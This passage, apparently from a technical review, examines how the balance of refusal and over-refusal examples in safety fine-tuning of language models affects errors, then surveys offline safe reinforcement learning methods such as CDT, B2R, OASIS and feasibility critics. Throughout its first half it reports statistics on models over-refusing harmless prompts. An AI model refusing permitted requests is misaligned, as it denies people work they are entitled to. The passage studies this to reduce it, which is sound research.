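The fall in harmful compliance from 1.45% to 1.10% could easily be chance, since on 2,000 prompts it is a drop from 29 unsafe answers to 22. The fall in over-refusal, from 20 prompts to 7, is less likely to be chance. If both falls were real, a change of proportions alone would not explain them, because it should shift the boundary by ln(r)/k and reduce one error while increasing the other. The safest reading is that over-refusal fell and harmful compliance did not noticeably rise.

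In every column, unsafe answers fell and over-refusal rose as the number of refusal examples increased from 1,000 to 1,400, as they would if the boundary had only moved. Along the diagonal, where the two kinds of example are equal in number, both errors fell between 1,000 and 1,200 of each kind (from 31 unsafe answers to 22, and from 11 refused prompts to 7). At 1,400 of each, the counts were 21 and 8. Adding both kinds together seems to have improved the boundary a little up to 1,200 of each and then stopped helping.

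The grid is too noisy to single out 1,200 as the right number. In the bottom row, over-refusal falls from 25 prompts to 12, rises to 21, then falls to 10. Adding 200 harmless examples is unlikely to have nearly doubled over-refusal, so individual cells are probably off by several prompts. The figures support nothing more precise than roughly equal numbers, about a thousand of each.

### Quantity and kind

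The harmful test prompts were more TRIDENT-Edge requests, and the harmless ones came from the same generator loop as the training data. The grid therefore measures how many examples a model needs to learn this generator's kind of look-alike. The final model refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts on the five public tests, about twenty times the 1.4% in the grid. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, which Li and colleagues set ten times higher for the final model than for the grid.

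Less is Safer also compares its training set with WildJailbreak, which is about a hundred times as large, and with a random sample of WildJailbreak the same size as its own set. All three models below started from the same Llama checkpoint and used the same training settings.

| | Less is Safer (2,400) | WildJailbreak sample (2,400) | All of WildJailbreak (262,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 34.8% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
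| FalseReject prompts refused | 10.5% | 52.2% | 48.7% |
| EvoRefuse prompts refused | 51.9% | 55.2% | 47.9% |
| PHTest prompts refused | 27.7% | 40.7% | 33.0% |
| OKTest prompts refused | 13.7% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe answers, average of six scores | 4.4% | 17.7% | 10.8% |

WildJailbreak's advantage on XSTest comes mostly from the kind of examples it contains. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the set, reports that GPT-4 wrote its 50,050 plain harmless prompts based on XSTest's categories. A random sample of 2,400 examples contains only about 460 of these prompts, yet training on it closes nearly four fifths of the gap between Less is Safer and the full set. The small sample also left the model more willing to answer harmful requests, which lowers refusals everywhere. But general leniency can't fully explain the result, because the same model refuses 12% of the prompts in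 one harmless test and 52% in another.

The results on FalseReject are the reverse. A hundredfold increase in WildJailbreak data reduced refusals by only 3.5 percentage points, and with a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, refusals rose from 53.5% to 56.3%. Less is Safer did far better on both models, with refusal rates of 10.5% and 8.9%. It adapts its loop and style of answer from FalseReject, which fits the pattern that each training set does best on the test it resembles.

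The other three tests are a fairer comparison. With Llama, Less is Safer beat the full WildJailbreak set on one of them and lost on two. With Qwen, it won on all three, refusing 14.2% of PHTest's prompts, for example, compared with 26.4% for the full set. A small, varied set can match a huge one on unfamiliar look-alikes, though the result depends on the model. More examples did help on OKTest and on harmful requests, where the full WildJailbreak set did clearly better than a small sample of it.

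The choice of seeds matters even when the number of examples and the generator stay the same. When Li and colleagues used a language model to identify safety-related features, instead of comparing how often each feature was active, average over-refusal on the Llama model rose from 27.7% to 39.1%.

### A missing kind can go unnoticed

WildJailbreak has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. *WildTeaming at Scale* mixed these with 300,000 general examples and left out parts in turn.

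| Parts included | XSTest safe prompts refused | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | Direct harmful requests answered (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Harmful parts only | 10.0% | 54.4% | 5.7% |
| Jailbreak-style parts only | 6.8% | 2.8% | 20.8% |

Leaving out the harmless examples had almost no effect on XSTest but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that the harmless examples were unnecessary. Training on the political boundary pairs of López-Ávila and colleagues also mainly affected the kind of request the pairs covered. It removed most refusals of harmless political requests, kept most refusals of harmful ones and had little effect on XSTest scores.

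This may be why estimates of how many examples are needed differ so much. Li and colleagues tested on one family of harmful requests and saw little improvement in safety beyond 1,000 refusals. The WildJailbreak researchers found that 2,000 safety examples helped a great deal. But they needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on a combined measure that covered both kinds of error on both plain and disguised requests. A model that has to handle more kinds of request is likely to need more examples.

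### Earlier training mixtures

The often repeated claim that over-refusal sets in above 2,000 safety examples traces back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The model trained with 2,000 gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts.

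But 2,000 was the largest number Bianchi and colleagues tried, so their experiment cannot show what happens above it, and over-refusal was already severe at 2,000. Their safety data also included no over-refusal examples. The figure comes from one mixture, so it is a poor general limit. Kim and Kim, for instance, changed over-refusal greatly just by rewording the refusals.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that the kind of harmful example mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...") complied with harmful commands ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on commands did. A developer who only counts refusals would miss this.

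Meta varied the amount of safety data on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. The over-refusal rate rose with the share of safety data, and the table shows the lowest and highest rates.

| Test prompts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.006% | 0.05% |
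| 210 harmless prompts with alarming words | 15% | 27% |

On ordinary prompts, refusals rose only from one to eight, and the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Anyone who watched only those two measures would have seen no real drawback to extra safety data. But the drawback was clear on prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. In one published example, a user asks for jokes for a comedy roast. The version trained on 10% of the safety data gave one with a mild disclaimer, while the version trained on 25% opened with a refusal.

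According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers to Llama 3's training data and used a higher proportion of them in the more difficult risk areas. It found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. To reach comparable safety, models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data to helpfulness data than models with 70 billion. The larger models were also better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. Meta therefore prepared different mixtures for different model sizes. The paper gives no ratios that others could copy, but its results suggest that a mixture tuned on a small model should not be reused on a large one.

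### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on a task such as mathematics or translation, which can weaken its refusals. The usual remedy is to mix in some safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind FalseReject, tested this remedy on seven tasks in *DataRx*, using one safety example for every hundred task examples. They chose the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

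| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe. For the maths task, which has 7,168 examples, one per cent is only about 72 safety examples, but they raised Llama 3's unsafe answers from 31% to 68%. This is probably because some of the supposedly safe answers are unsafe. For example, the original model refuses to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food, but the answer in the data set starts to help. Training on that example moves the boundary towards answering harmful requests, and adding more examples like it moves the boundary further.

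The selection method compares each reference answer with the model's own answer. Using hidden states, it scores how much more each answer resembles a typical refusal than a typical harmful answer, then picks the examples where the reference answer improves most on the model's. This favours requests the model currently gets wrong, and it also filters out bad reference answers. Much of the benefit may come from the filtering. A simpler method that kept only genuine refusals and balanced them across kinds of harm lowered Llama 3's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, although that was still worse than adding no safety data.

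Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data for the maths task. With random BeaverTails examples, safety got worse as the proportion rose. With Aegis, a small amount helped greatly, but adding more sometimes raised the number of unsafe answers again. They suggest, but did not test, that the model overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the added examples. Over-refusal on XSTest generally rose as safety improved.

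General data can have equally irregular effects on over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small model for Brazilian Portuguese. When its refusal data was expanded without adding general examples, the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. To test whether the share was responsible, the paper compares six models trained on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, with only the general data varied. On 184 harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 9.2% with a 10% general share, 5.4% with 30%, 21.2% with 50%, and 9.2% again with 60%.

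The difference between 5.4% and 21.2% is 29 prompts, too many for the choice of test prompts to explain. But each share had only one training run, so random variation between runs could explain much of it. Either way, a developer who had tried only the 30% and 50% mixtures would have drawn a confident and probably false conclusion about general data.

### A small two-way sweep

No published ratio transfers reliably, so a developer has to find one for each model and policy. Developers can usually afford about a dozen training runs to test different ratios. Li and colleagues, for example, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 2,400 examples in about one GPU-hour.

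1. Read at least 100 random examples from each pool and check that the answers match the labels. If 5% of a pool is wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain a bad example. Clean the pool before going on.
2. Fix everything except the two counts. Use the model size, general data, style of refusal and training settings planned for the final model.
3. Choose harmful and harmless test prompts from at least two sources that played no part in making the training data. Set a ceiling for harmful compliance before looking at any results. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 4% from one of 2%, a developer needs about 1,100 prompts for each model.
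4. Train nine models, combining 300, 600 or 1,200 refusals with 300, 600 or 1,200 over-refusal examples. Each larger set should contain the smaller one. Doubling the counts produces differences that are easier to see than steps of 200 do.
5. Train the middle combination twice more with different random seeds. The spread between its three results shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
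6. Discard every combination above the ceiling for harmful compliance and take the one with the least over-refusal from the rest.

Comparing neighbouring combinations shows how much reducing one error increases the other. Li and colleagues provide an extreme case with three training sets of 2,400 examples. Moving from refusals only to an even mixture cut average over-refusal on the public tests by 28.8 percentage points and added 2.3 points of unsafe answers. Few developers would accept the next step, to over-refusal data only, which cut over-refusal by another 9.6 points but added 23.0 points of unsafe answers.

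After choosing a combination, the developer doubles both counts and trains again, with repeated seeds. If one error falls by more than the spread between seeds and the other does not rise by more than that, the extra data helped and another doubling is worth trying. If neither error falls by that much, the developer should stop and keep the smaller set. If either gets clearly worse, the developer should check the new examples before adding more.

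Once the sweep reaches its stopping point, more of the same examples will not help, even if over-refusal is still too high. The developer should then look at which harmless prompts the model refuses, add a few hundred of that kind, and repeat the sweep around the chosen combination. On the grid for Less is Safer, the last step along the diagonal changed each error by only one prompt, so 1,200 of each was a reasonable place to stop. The 34.8% refusal rate on XSTest points to a missing kind of example, probably short questions with words that have two meanings. The small WildJailbreak sample suggests that a few hundred of these might help a lot, but the developer would then need a different test to check whether the improvement extends beyond XSTest's categories.

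## Learning cost limits and safe states from recorded behaviour

A controller that learns from recorded runs can lack borderline examples, just as a model that learns to refuse can. Collecting more means operating a machine close to its cost limit, so most methods try to extract more information from existing runs.

### A limit on average cost

Researchers usually describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state, a distribution of starting states, and two functions that give the reward r and the cost c of each step. If R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of a run τ, the aim is to find the policy that

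maximises E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.

In the offline setting, the learner cannot test a policy before deployment.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its runs and 40 in the other half satisfies a limit of κ = 20. This is acceptable for motor wear but not for collisions, which require constraints on individual states.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that biased estimates do more damage for costs than for rewards. Adding 3 to every policy's estimated reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but costs have to stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 20. If the estimates are 3 too low, a policy with a true cost of 22 is estimated at 19 and passes. If they are 3 too high, a policy with a true cost of 18 is estimated at 21 and fails.

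Staying within a cost limit is harder to learn from data in which the runs that break it earn more reward than the safe ones. Liu and colleagues compare the best reward among runs within the limit with the best reward among runs at or above it. If the safe runs earn more, a learner trained only to maximise reward will tend to stay within the limit anyway. To test this, they deleted the runs that broke the limit and earned more than runs exactly at it, then trained three methods that ignore cost. On two robot tasks, the average cost of one method, the Decision Transformer, fell from 3.58 to 0.97 times the limit, with no loss of reward. The other two also came within the limit but lost 12% and 21% of their reward.

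### Asking a model for a given cost

Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) turns the problem into supervised learning. At each step of a recorded run, it takes as input the reward still to come, the cost still to come (the *cost-to-go*), the current state and the recent history. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, with a small bonus for keeping the distribution over actions broad.

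In deployment nobody knows the future cost, so the operator sets the first cost-to-go to a target, κ. The system then subtracts each cost as it occurs, which *CORMA* (2026) writes as C₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Cₜ − cₜ. If κ is 20 and the first step has a cost of 2, the next input is 18. The operator can change the limit by changing κ, without retraining.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive what such a model learns from unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s in the recorded behaviour, and F the requested reward and cost. The learned policy is

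π(a | s, F) = β(a | s) · P(F | s, a) / P(F | s).

Suppose the recorded drivers overtook in half the runs and waited in the other half. A particular reward and a cost of 20 resulted from 30% of the runs with overtaking and 10% of the runs with waiting, which is 20% of all runs. If the operator requests that reward and cost, the policy overtakes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 75%.

Given a target cost of 20, the policy imitates runs that cost exactly 20, although the operator wanted at most 20. A run that finished the task well at a cost of 12 influences this behaviour only to the extent that the network generalises between targets. If 1,000 runs have costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 20 lie within 1 of the limit, and half of those exceed it. If the costs cluster below 10 and above 60, no runs lie that close to the limit.

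### Too few runs near the limit

The theorem that Bai and colleagues prove shows one effect of this scarcity. Let α be the smallest probability, over the starting states, that a recorded run has exactly the requested reward and cost. Let H be the number of steps and ε the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome. The gap between the requested and the achieved reward is then at most a constant times

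ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Reducing α from 10% to 1% raises this limit by a factor of 8.5. When matching runs are rare, the few that exist may have got their result by luck, and imitating their actions will not reproduce it.

Bai and colleagues give the same formula for cost, but the inequality they print limits only how far the cost can fall below the target. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how far it can rise above the target, which the same style of proof would probably supply. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, which is a bigger gap. Under that assumption, if every action had a fixed outcome, ε and the error would both be zero, however rare the matching runs were. With a real data set, a network with only three matching runs in its training data can also learn the wrong actions.

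Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by relabelling. They pick a cost limit at random and a reward higher than any recorded run earned at that cost. They then copy the most rewarding run within the limit, add one constant to its reward-to-go and another to its cost-to-go so that both match the chosen values, and add the copy to the data. From these copies, the policy learns to accept less reward rather than exceed the limit when an operator asks for more reward than the limit allows. Across five robot tasks, average cost was 1.54 times the limit without the copies and 0.72 times with them, while reward fell only from 85 to 83 on a scale of 100.

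These tests favoured CDT because the data covered costs and rewards more evenly than logs from a working system probably would. Liu and colleagues collected runs while gradually raising the cost limit, then thinned out the densest parts of the data.

A controller makes small errors at every step, so it needs training runs below the limit as well as at it. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple driving task that rewards speed but penalises speeds above 10. A policy trained only on runs at a speed of 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one that also learned from slower runs drove smoothly below it.

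### Moving safe runs up to the limit

Su and colleagues extend the relabelling to every safe run. Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), has three steps:

1. Discard every run whose total cost C exceeds κ.
2. Add κ − C to each cost-to-go in the remaining runs.
3. Train a model much like CDT on the result, with a position encoding that represents how far apart two steps are.

If κ = 20 and a run's three steps cost 2, 3 and 0, the cost-to-go at each step is 5, 3 and 0. The total is 5, so B2R adds 15 to each value and gets 20, 18 and 15. In deployment, the input also starts at 20 and drops to 18 after a step that costs 2, so this low-cost run now trains the policy on the same inputs it will receive.

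Su and colleagues tried other ways to make the sequence start at κ. Spreading the extra 15 evenly over the steps gives 20, 13, 5, and multiplying every value by four gives 20, 12, 0. Both sequences fall by more than the first step's real cost, so they no longer match deployment. On nine tasks, the constant shift gave the best balance of reward and cost, but every version did better than no shift, which raised costs on nearly all the tasks and left rewards unchanged. Omitting the filter also raised costs and made results less stable.

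### What the shifted number means

The shifted cost-to-go is the budget that remains. The original cost-to-go is C minus the cost so far, so adding κ − C gives κ minus the cost so far. The input is now a record of past cost instead of a forecast of future cost. The shift therefore does not mislabel a run that cost 5 as one that used the full budget of 20.

Because the first input is now always κ, it carries no information about which runs were low-cost, and an operator can't request a lower-cost run by entering a smaller number. Changing κ also changes which runs pass the filter, so it normally requires retraining. Su and colleagues show that one model can cover several limits if its training data include a separately filtered and shifted copy of the runs for each limit. On three tasks, a model trained for limits of 10, 20 and 40 did about as well as three separate models.

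Since the cost input no longer separates low-cost runs from high-cost ones, the requested reward has to do so. Suppose that of 100 safe runs, 90 had a cost of 5 and earned 50 points, while 10 had a cost of 19 and earned 90. A policy asked for 90 points will imitate those 10 runs. So when the highest-earning safe runs are the ones near the limit, a policy asked for a high reward still has few examples to learn from, even though B2R removed that scarcity from the cost input.

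Training data are also scarce for a policy that spends its budget early. An input of 1 halfway through a run occurs in training only if a recorded run had spent 19 by then and at most 1 afterwards. An input below zero never occurs, because the filter has removed every run that went over the limit, so the policy has no examples of how to recover after breaking it.

### Results on 38 tasks

Su and colleagues tested B2R on DSRL, a public benchmark of robot and driving tasks. In this table, rewards are scaled by the lowest and highest rewards recorded for each task, and costs are multiples of the cost limit. Cloning means imitating the recorded actions in safe runs, without a reward or cost target.

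| | Tasks within the limit | SafetyGym reward / cost | BulletGym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe runs | 31 of 38 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 of 38 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| B2R | 35 of 38 | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

Most of the safety comes from the filter. Simply cloning the safe runs keeps 31 tasks within the limit, ten more than CDT. B2R keeps another four within the limit, but its main advantage over cloning is higher reward. On the SafetyGym robot tasks, B2R earns less reward than CDT (0.42 against 0.54) but has a lower cost (0.73 against 1.06). On the MetaDrive driving tasks, it earns more reward than CDT and has a lower cost, so caution does not always reduce reward.

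B2R exceeded the cost limit on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle by 36% to 114%. Su and colleagues attribute this to data in which high rewards coincide with high-cost actions and few runs show precise control near the boundary. Relabelling cannot supply the missing borderline examples.

The count of 35 also leaves out some violations, because each score is an average over three limits. On one driving task, *easysparse*, B2R's average score is 0.70, which passes, but in a separate test with κ = 20 its cost was 1.08 times the limit. For a developer who plans to use one limit, the score for that limit is more relevant than the average.

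A much simpler remedy would be to give CDT a cost target below the real limit. Su and colleagues tried targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of κ on four tasks. Lower targets reduced the cost on three of them, but CDT was already within the limit on those three. On the fourth, *mediummean*, the cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 times the limit whatever the target. They conclude that a safety margin cannot replace region-wide training. The evidence is thin because it rests on one task, and CDT's cost on that task was only 0.75 in the main results. A developer who already uses CDT loses little by trying a lower target first.

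B2R also needs enough safe runs. With κ = 10 and 5% of the safe data, its cost was 2.5 times the limit on BallCircle and 2.4 times on DroneCircle, but with 20% it was within the limit on both. Su and colleagues describe the decline with less data as graceful. But on *mediummean*, the cost was 0.33 with 5% of the data, 2.57 with 20% and 0.09 with 50%, so a small data set can produce a safe or an unsafe policy largely by chance.

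### The guarantee and its assumptions

Su and colleagues also offer a theorem. It treats the policy as if it predicted the cost of each step, with an average error of at most σ. The predicted total over H steps must stay at least δ/2 below κ, and σH must be smaller than δ. If C_max is the largest possible cost of one step, the theorem states that

Pr[C(τ) ≤ κ] ≥ 1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2H·C_max²)).

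Most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. B2R outputs actions, not predicted costs, so nobody can measure σ directly. The method does not create the margin δ, because the filter accepts runs with a cost of exactly κ.

The proof also gives a weaker bound than the one stated. It adds a planned cost of at most κ − δ/2 to an error of at most δ, which gives κ + δ/2. With κ = 20 and δ = 4, the proof shows only that the cost probably stays below 22, not below 20.

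Even if the formula held as stated, its guarantee would be weak. For a run of 200 steps that each cost at most 1, with δ = 4 and σ = 0.01, it guarantees only a 1% chance of staying within the limit. A 95% guarantee would need δ − σH to be about 35, more than the whole budget of 20. The case for B2R therefore depends on its benchmark results.

According to a further theorem, B2R's best reward is at least as high as the best reward from training only on runs near the limit. This is true of the best run in the data, because the set of all safe runs includes the safe runs near the limit, but it does not imply that the policy trained with B2R gets a higher reward.

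### Keeping runs on both sides

B2R's filter treats a run that cost 21 like one that cost 80, although the first may be nearly as good a model as a run that cost 19. Bai and colleagues keep all the runs and weight them instead. Their method, RCDT, gives a run the weight

W = exp(αR) · σ(γ(c − C)),

where c is a reference cost, α and γ are settings, and σ is the logistic function. With γ = 0.5, the logistic factor is 0.5 for a run at the reference cost, 0.27 for a run that costs 2 more and 0.007 for one that costs 10 more. Higher reward raises the weight, so a very rewarding run just over the limit can still outweigh a dull one below it.

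RCDT adds two *critics*, networks that estimate the reward and the cost still to come after an action. Training favours actions with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost. The weight λ on the cost rises when the average cost estimate is above a reference value κ and falls when the average is below κ.

This average is lower than a run's total cost because it covers steps from all parts of the run, and the cost still to come shrinks as the run goes on. If a run costs 20 in evenly spread steps, the estimate starts near 20, ends near 0 and averages about 10. With κ = 20, the penalty would therefore start to grow only when runs cost about 40. Bai and colleagues describe κ as a reference level for training, not a hard limit, so a developer can set it lower.

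On average, RCDT earned more reward than CDT at a lower cost in each of the benchmark's three groups of tasks. On MetaDrive, the average reward rose from 0.40 to 0.69 and the average cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. RCDT's average cost exceeded the limit on five of the 34 tasks tested and was 0.98 or 0.99 on several others. Those last averages satisfy a limit on average cost, but many individual runs probably exceed it. B2R's larger margin makes it the safer choice if each run must stay within the limit.

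### Data sets with a region missing

All these methods need the data to contain suitable runs. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) study what happens when it doesn't. They compare the recorded behaviour with the best policy that respects the cost limit. A *tempting* data set comes from behaviour that earns more reward than this policy, which is possible only by breaking the limit, so it contains few safe runs. A *conservative* data set comes from behaviour with lower reward and lower cost than this policy. A *hybrid* data set has low-cost runs with low rewards and high-cost runs with high rewards, but few runs with medium cost and medium reward.

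If the limit lies in the middle of the cost range, the hybrid data set resembles the earlier example of two hundred requests with none near the threshold. In the tempting data set, examples are scarce on only one side of the limit. Many offline methods stay close to the recorded behaviour to avoid untested actions, which causes them to exceed the limit when trained on tempting data.

Reweighting is the natural first remedy, and Yao and colleagues found that it works when the data cover the whole range of costs and rewards. It fails when part of that range is empty, because there are no runs there to reweight. For example, if the lowest cost in a data set is 40, the weighted average cost is at least 40 whatever the weights.

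Hybrid data can produce a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose half the runs cost 5, half cost 60, and the limit κ is 20. Giving the high-cost runs 27% of the weight brings the average to about 20, which satisfies the constraint, but the learner still has no example of a moderate-cost run. A policy that copied this mixture would stay far below the limit in most runs and reach three times the limit in about a quarter of them.

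The printed formula for the reweighting experiment presumably needs a minus sign on its second term. It makes the weight proportional to exp(α₁R² + α₂(C − κ)²), with α₁ and α₂ both equal to 1, so the weight grows as the cost moves away from κ in either direction.

### Generating the missing runs

OASIS fills the empty region with a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to short sequences of recorded states and teaches the network to remove it, given the cost and reward of the sequence. In a quarter of cases, training hides the cost and reward, so the network also learns what sequences look like in general. Generation then has four steps:

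1. Take a real state from the data and follow it with pure noise.
2. Remove the noise in stages, each time exaggerating the difference between the network's output with the desired cost and reward and its output without them.
3. Use a second network to infer which action leads from each state to the next.
4. Use two more networks to estimate the reward and cost of each step.

An ordinary offline method, BCQ-Lag, then learns a policy from the generated data.

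The generator can join pieces of different runs, such as a careful approach from one and a fast exit from another, to produce a medium-cost run that nobody recorded. Unlike SMOTE's interpolated examples, these runs can lie closer to the boundary than any real one, but their labels are less certain. The networks that estimate actions and costs were trained on the same incomplete data, so their errors are likely to be largest in the region the generator is supposed to fill.

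This table gives results for tempting data with κ = 20. The reward is a share of the highest reward in the data.

| Method | BallCircle reward / cost | DroneRun reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag on the original data | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.76 / 5.19 |
| CDT on the original data | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.84 / 7.56 |
| BCQ-Lag on data from a simpler generator | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.21 / 2.80 |
| OASIS | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.79 |

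The comparison with BCQ-Lag on the original data is the most informative, because only the data differ. On BallCircle, the generated data cut the cost by more than 80% and the reward by only 8%. On DroneRun, the generated data brought the cost below the limit, which none of the eight other methods did, but the drone earned almost no reward. A policy that hardly does the task can easily avoid violations, so the DroneRun result is a success only for safety.

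OASIS's average cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks, though results varied between training runs. On BallCircle, the cost was 0.72 with 10 denoising steps, 0.45 with 20 and 0.99 with 40, while the reward hardly changed.

Yao and colleagues also varied the amount of generated data on BallCircle. A generated set less than 2% as large as the original was still enough to train a good policy, which supports the idea that a few examples in the right place can be more useful than many elsewhere. However, the diffusion model first learned from the original data, so the result does not show that a developer needs only 2% as many recordings.

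The theory behind OASIS assumes that the generator and the action network are accurate on the states that the best safe policy would visit. A tempting data set has the fewest recordings of those states. The theory bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit by the total error times 2C_max/(1 − γ), where C_max is the maximum cost of a step and γ discounts later costs. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the factor is 200, so a total error of 0.05 could allow a cost 10 above the limit.

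Su and colleagues' comparison of B2R with OASIS does not show which method is better. They report an average reward of 0.63 for B2R and 0.55 for OASIS on six tasks, but the OASIS scores are identical to those Yao and colleagues obtained on tempting data at a single cost limit, while the B2R scores come from the standard benchmark at three limits. B2R is the simpler choice when the data contain plenty of safe runs. If few runs are safe, it discards nearly all the data, and a generator or new recordings are needed.

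### Limits on single states

A limit on total cost permits some violations, whereas a car near a pedestrian must never enter certain states. However, a collision can become unavoidable before any cost is recorded. A car travelling at v = 20 metres per second that can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the recorded cost is still zero, but no action can prevent a collision.

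A *barrier function* B(s) marks the states from which the system can stay safe. It is zero or positive for those states and negative for all others. For the car, with obstacle distance d, one choice is

B = d − v²/(2b),

which is 20 at a distance of 60 metres and −10 at 30 metres. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

B(s′) ≥ (1 − a)·B(s),

where s′ is the next state and a is a number between 0 and 1. If B starts at or above zero, it can never become negative.

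With a = 0.1 and steps of a tenth of a second, a car with B = 20 may coast, because it travels 2 metres and B falls to 18, the lowest permitted value. With B = 5, the lowest permitted value is 4.5 and coasting would reduce B to 3, so the car must brake. At B = 0, only full braking is allowed. The controller becomes stricter as the car approaches the edge, instead of reacting after the car crosses it.

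For most machines, nobody can write down B, so a network has to learn it or something equivalent. A *feasibility critic* estimates the worst violation that will follow from a state even if the system acts as well as possible. Let h(s) be positive when state s itself breaks the rule. For a system whose actions have fixed outcomes, the critic should satisfy

V(s) = max(h(s), minₐ V(s′)).

The car at 30 metres has a negative h, but its V is positive because every action leads to a crash. The learned boundary lies where V = 0.

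With offline data, the minimum should cover only actions that the recordings support, because the critic can only guess at the value of an untried action. The formula always picks the lowest value, so a single falsely optimistic guess can make a doomed state look safe. FISOR, a 2024 method, therefore looks for the largest feasible region that the data support, as Bai and colleagues describe it, and then imitates recorded actions with weights that depend on feasibility. FAWAC, also from 2024, uses a feasibility critic to give unsafe actions less weight, according to Su and colleagues.

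### Finding the edge of the safe set

Most recorded states lie well inside the safe set. A 2-metre error in the critic's estimate for the car makes no difference at B = 20, but at B = 1 it makes a doomed state indistinguishable from a safe one. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all states, so it gives little weight to the few where an error matters.

Developers can correct this by sampling states near the edge more often. With a simulator, they can start new runs there and observe whether the system recovers. The straddle rule applies here too, since a state near V = 0 is worth testing only if its value is still uncertain. Without a simulator, they can only resample the edge states already in the data, which makes the network fit those states more closely but gives no information about the gaps between them.

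A safety boundary is harder to learn from recordings of experts, because experts avoid unsafe states and the data may contain none. In that case, a learner can use the outermost expert states as a substitute for the boundary. One way to find them is to list each state's k nearest neighbours and count how often each state appears on the other states' lists. States at the edge of the data appear less often than those in the middle.

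For five states at positions 1 to 5, with k = 2, the state at 3 appears on four nearest-neighbour lists, those at 2 and 4 on two each, and those at 1 and 5 on one each. The method correctly identifies the states at 1 and 5 as the edge. Training then makes the barrier function positive at the inner states and zero or negative at the edge states.

The recordings show only what the experts chose to do, and the safe range may be wider. If a driver who could stop in 40 metres always keeps 60 metres away, the learned boundary will be 20 metres too cautious. This error is the counterpart of over-refusal, and more recordings of the same driver will not fix it. The method can also put a boundary in the middle of the safe set, where there are few recordings. A developer can reduce both errors with a physical model of the machine or with supervised tests that approach the edge of the safe set.

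### When a feasibility boundary is wrong

Bai and colleagues' results for FISOR show that cost and reward depend heavily on where the feasibility boundary falls. On the BulletGym and MetaDrive tasks, FISOR's average cost was 0.03 and 0.08 times the limit, respectively, but its reward was 0.39 and 0.36, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for RCDT. Its cost was below 0.4 times the limit on 11 of the 17 SafetyGym tasks, but ranged from 1.67 to 18 times the limit on the other six.

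FISOR was therefore either far inside the limit or well beyond it. A sharp but misplaced boundary would produce this pattern. A method that classifies single states also doesn't track past costs, so it can misclassify states at every step, whereas the shrinking budget in CDT or B2R gives the policy some signal that it has incurred too much cost. Bai and colleagues did not examine the learned regions, so this explanation is a guess.

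The training data also matter. On DroneRun, FISOR's cost was 0.16 times the limit with the standard data and 2.52 times the limit with the tempting data that Yao and colleagues used. The two cost limits were different, but the comparison suggests that a feasibility critic needs safe examples as much as the other methods do.

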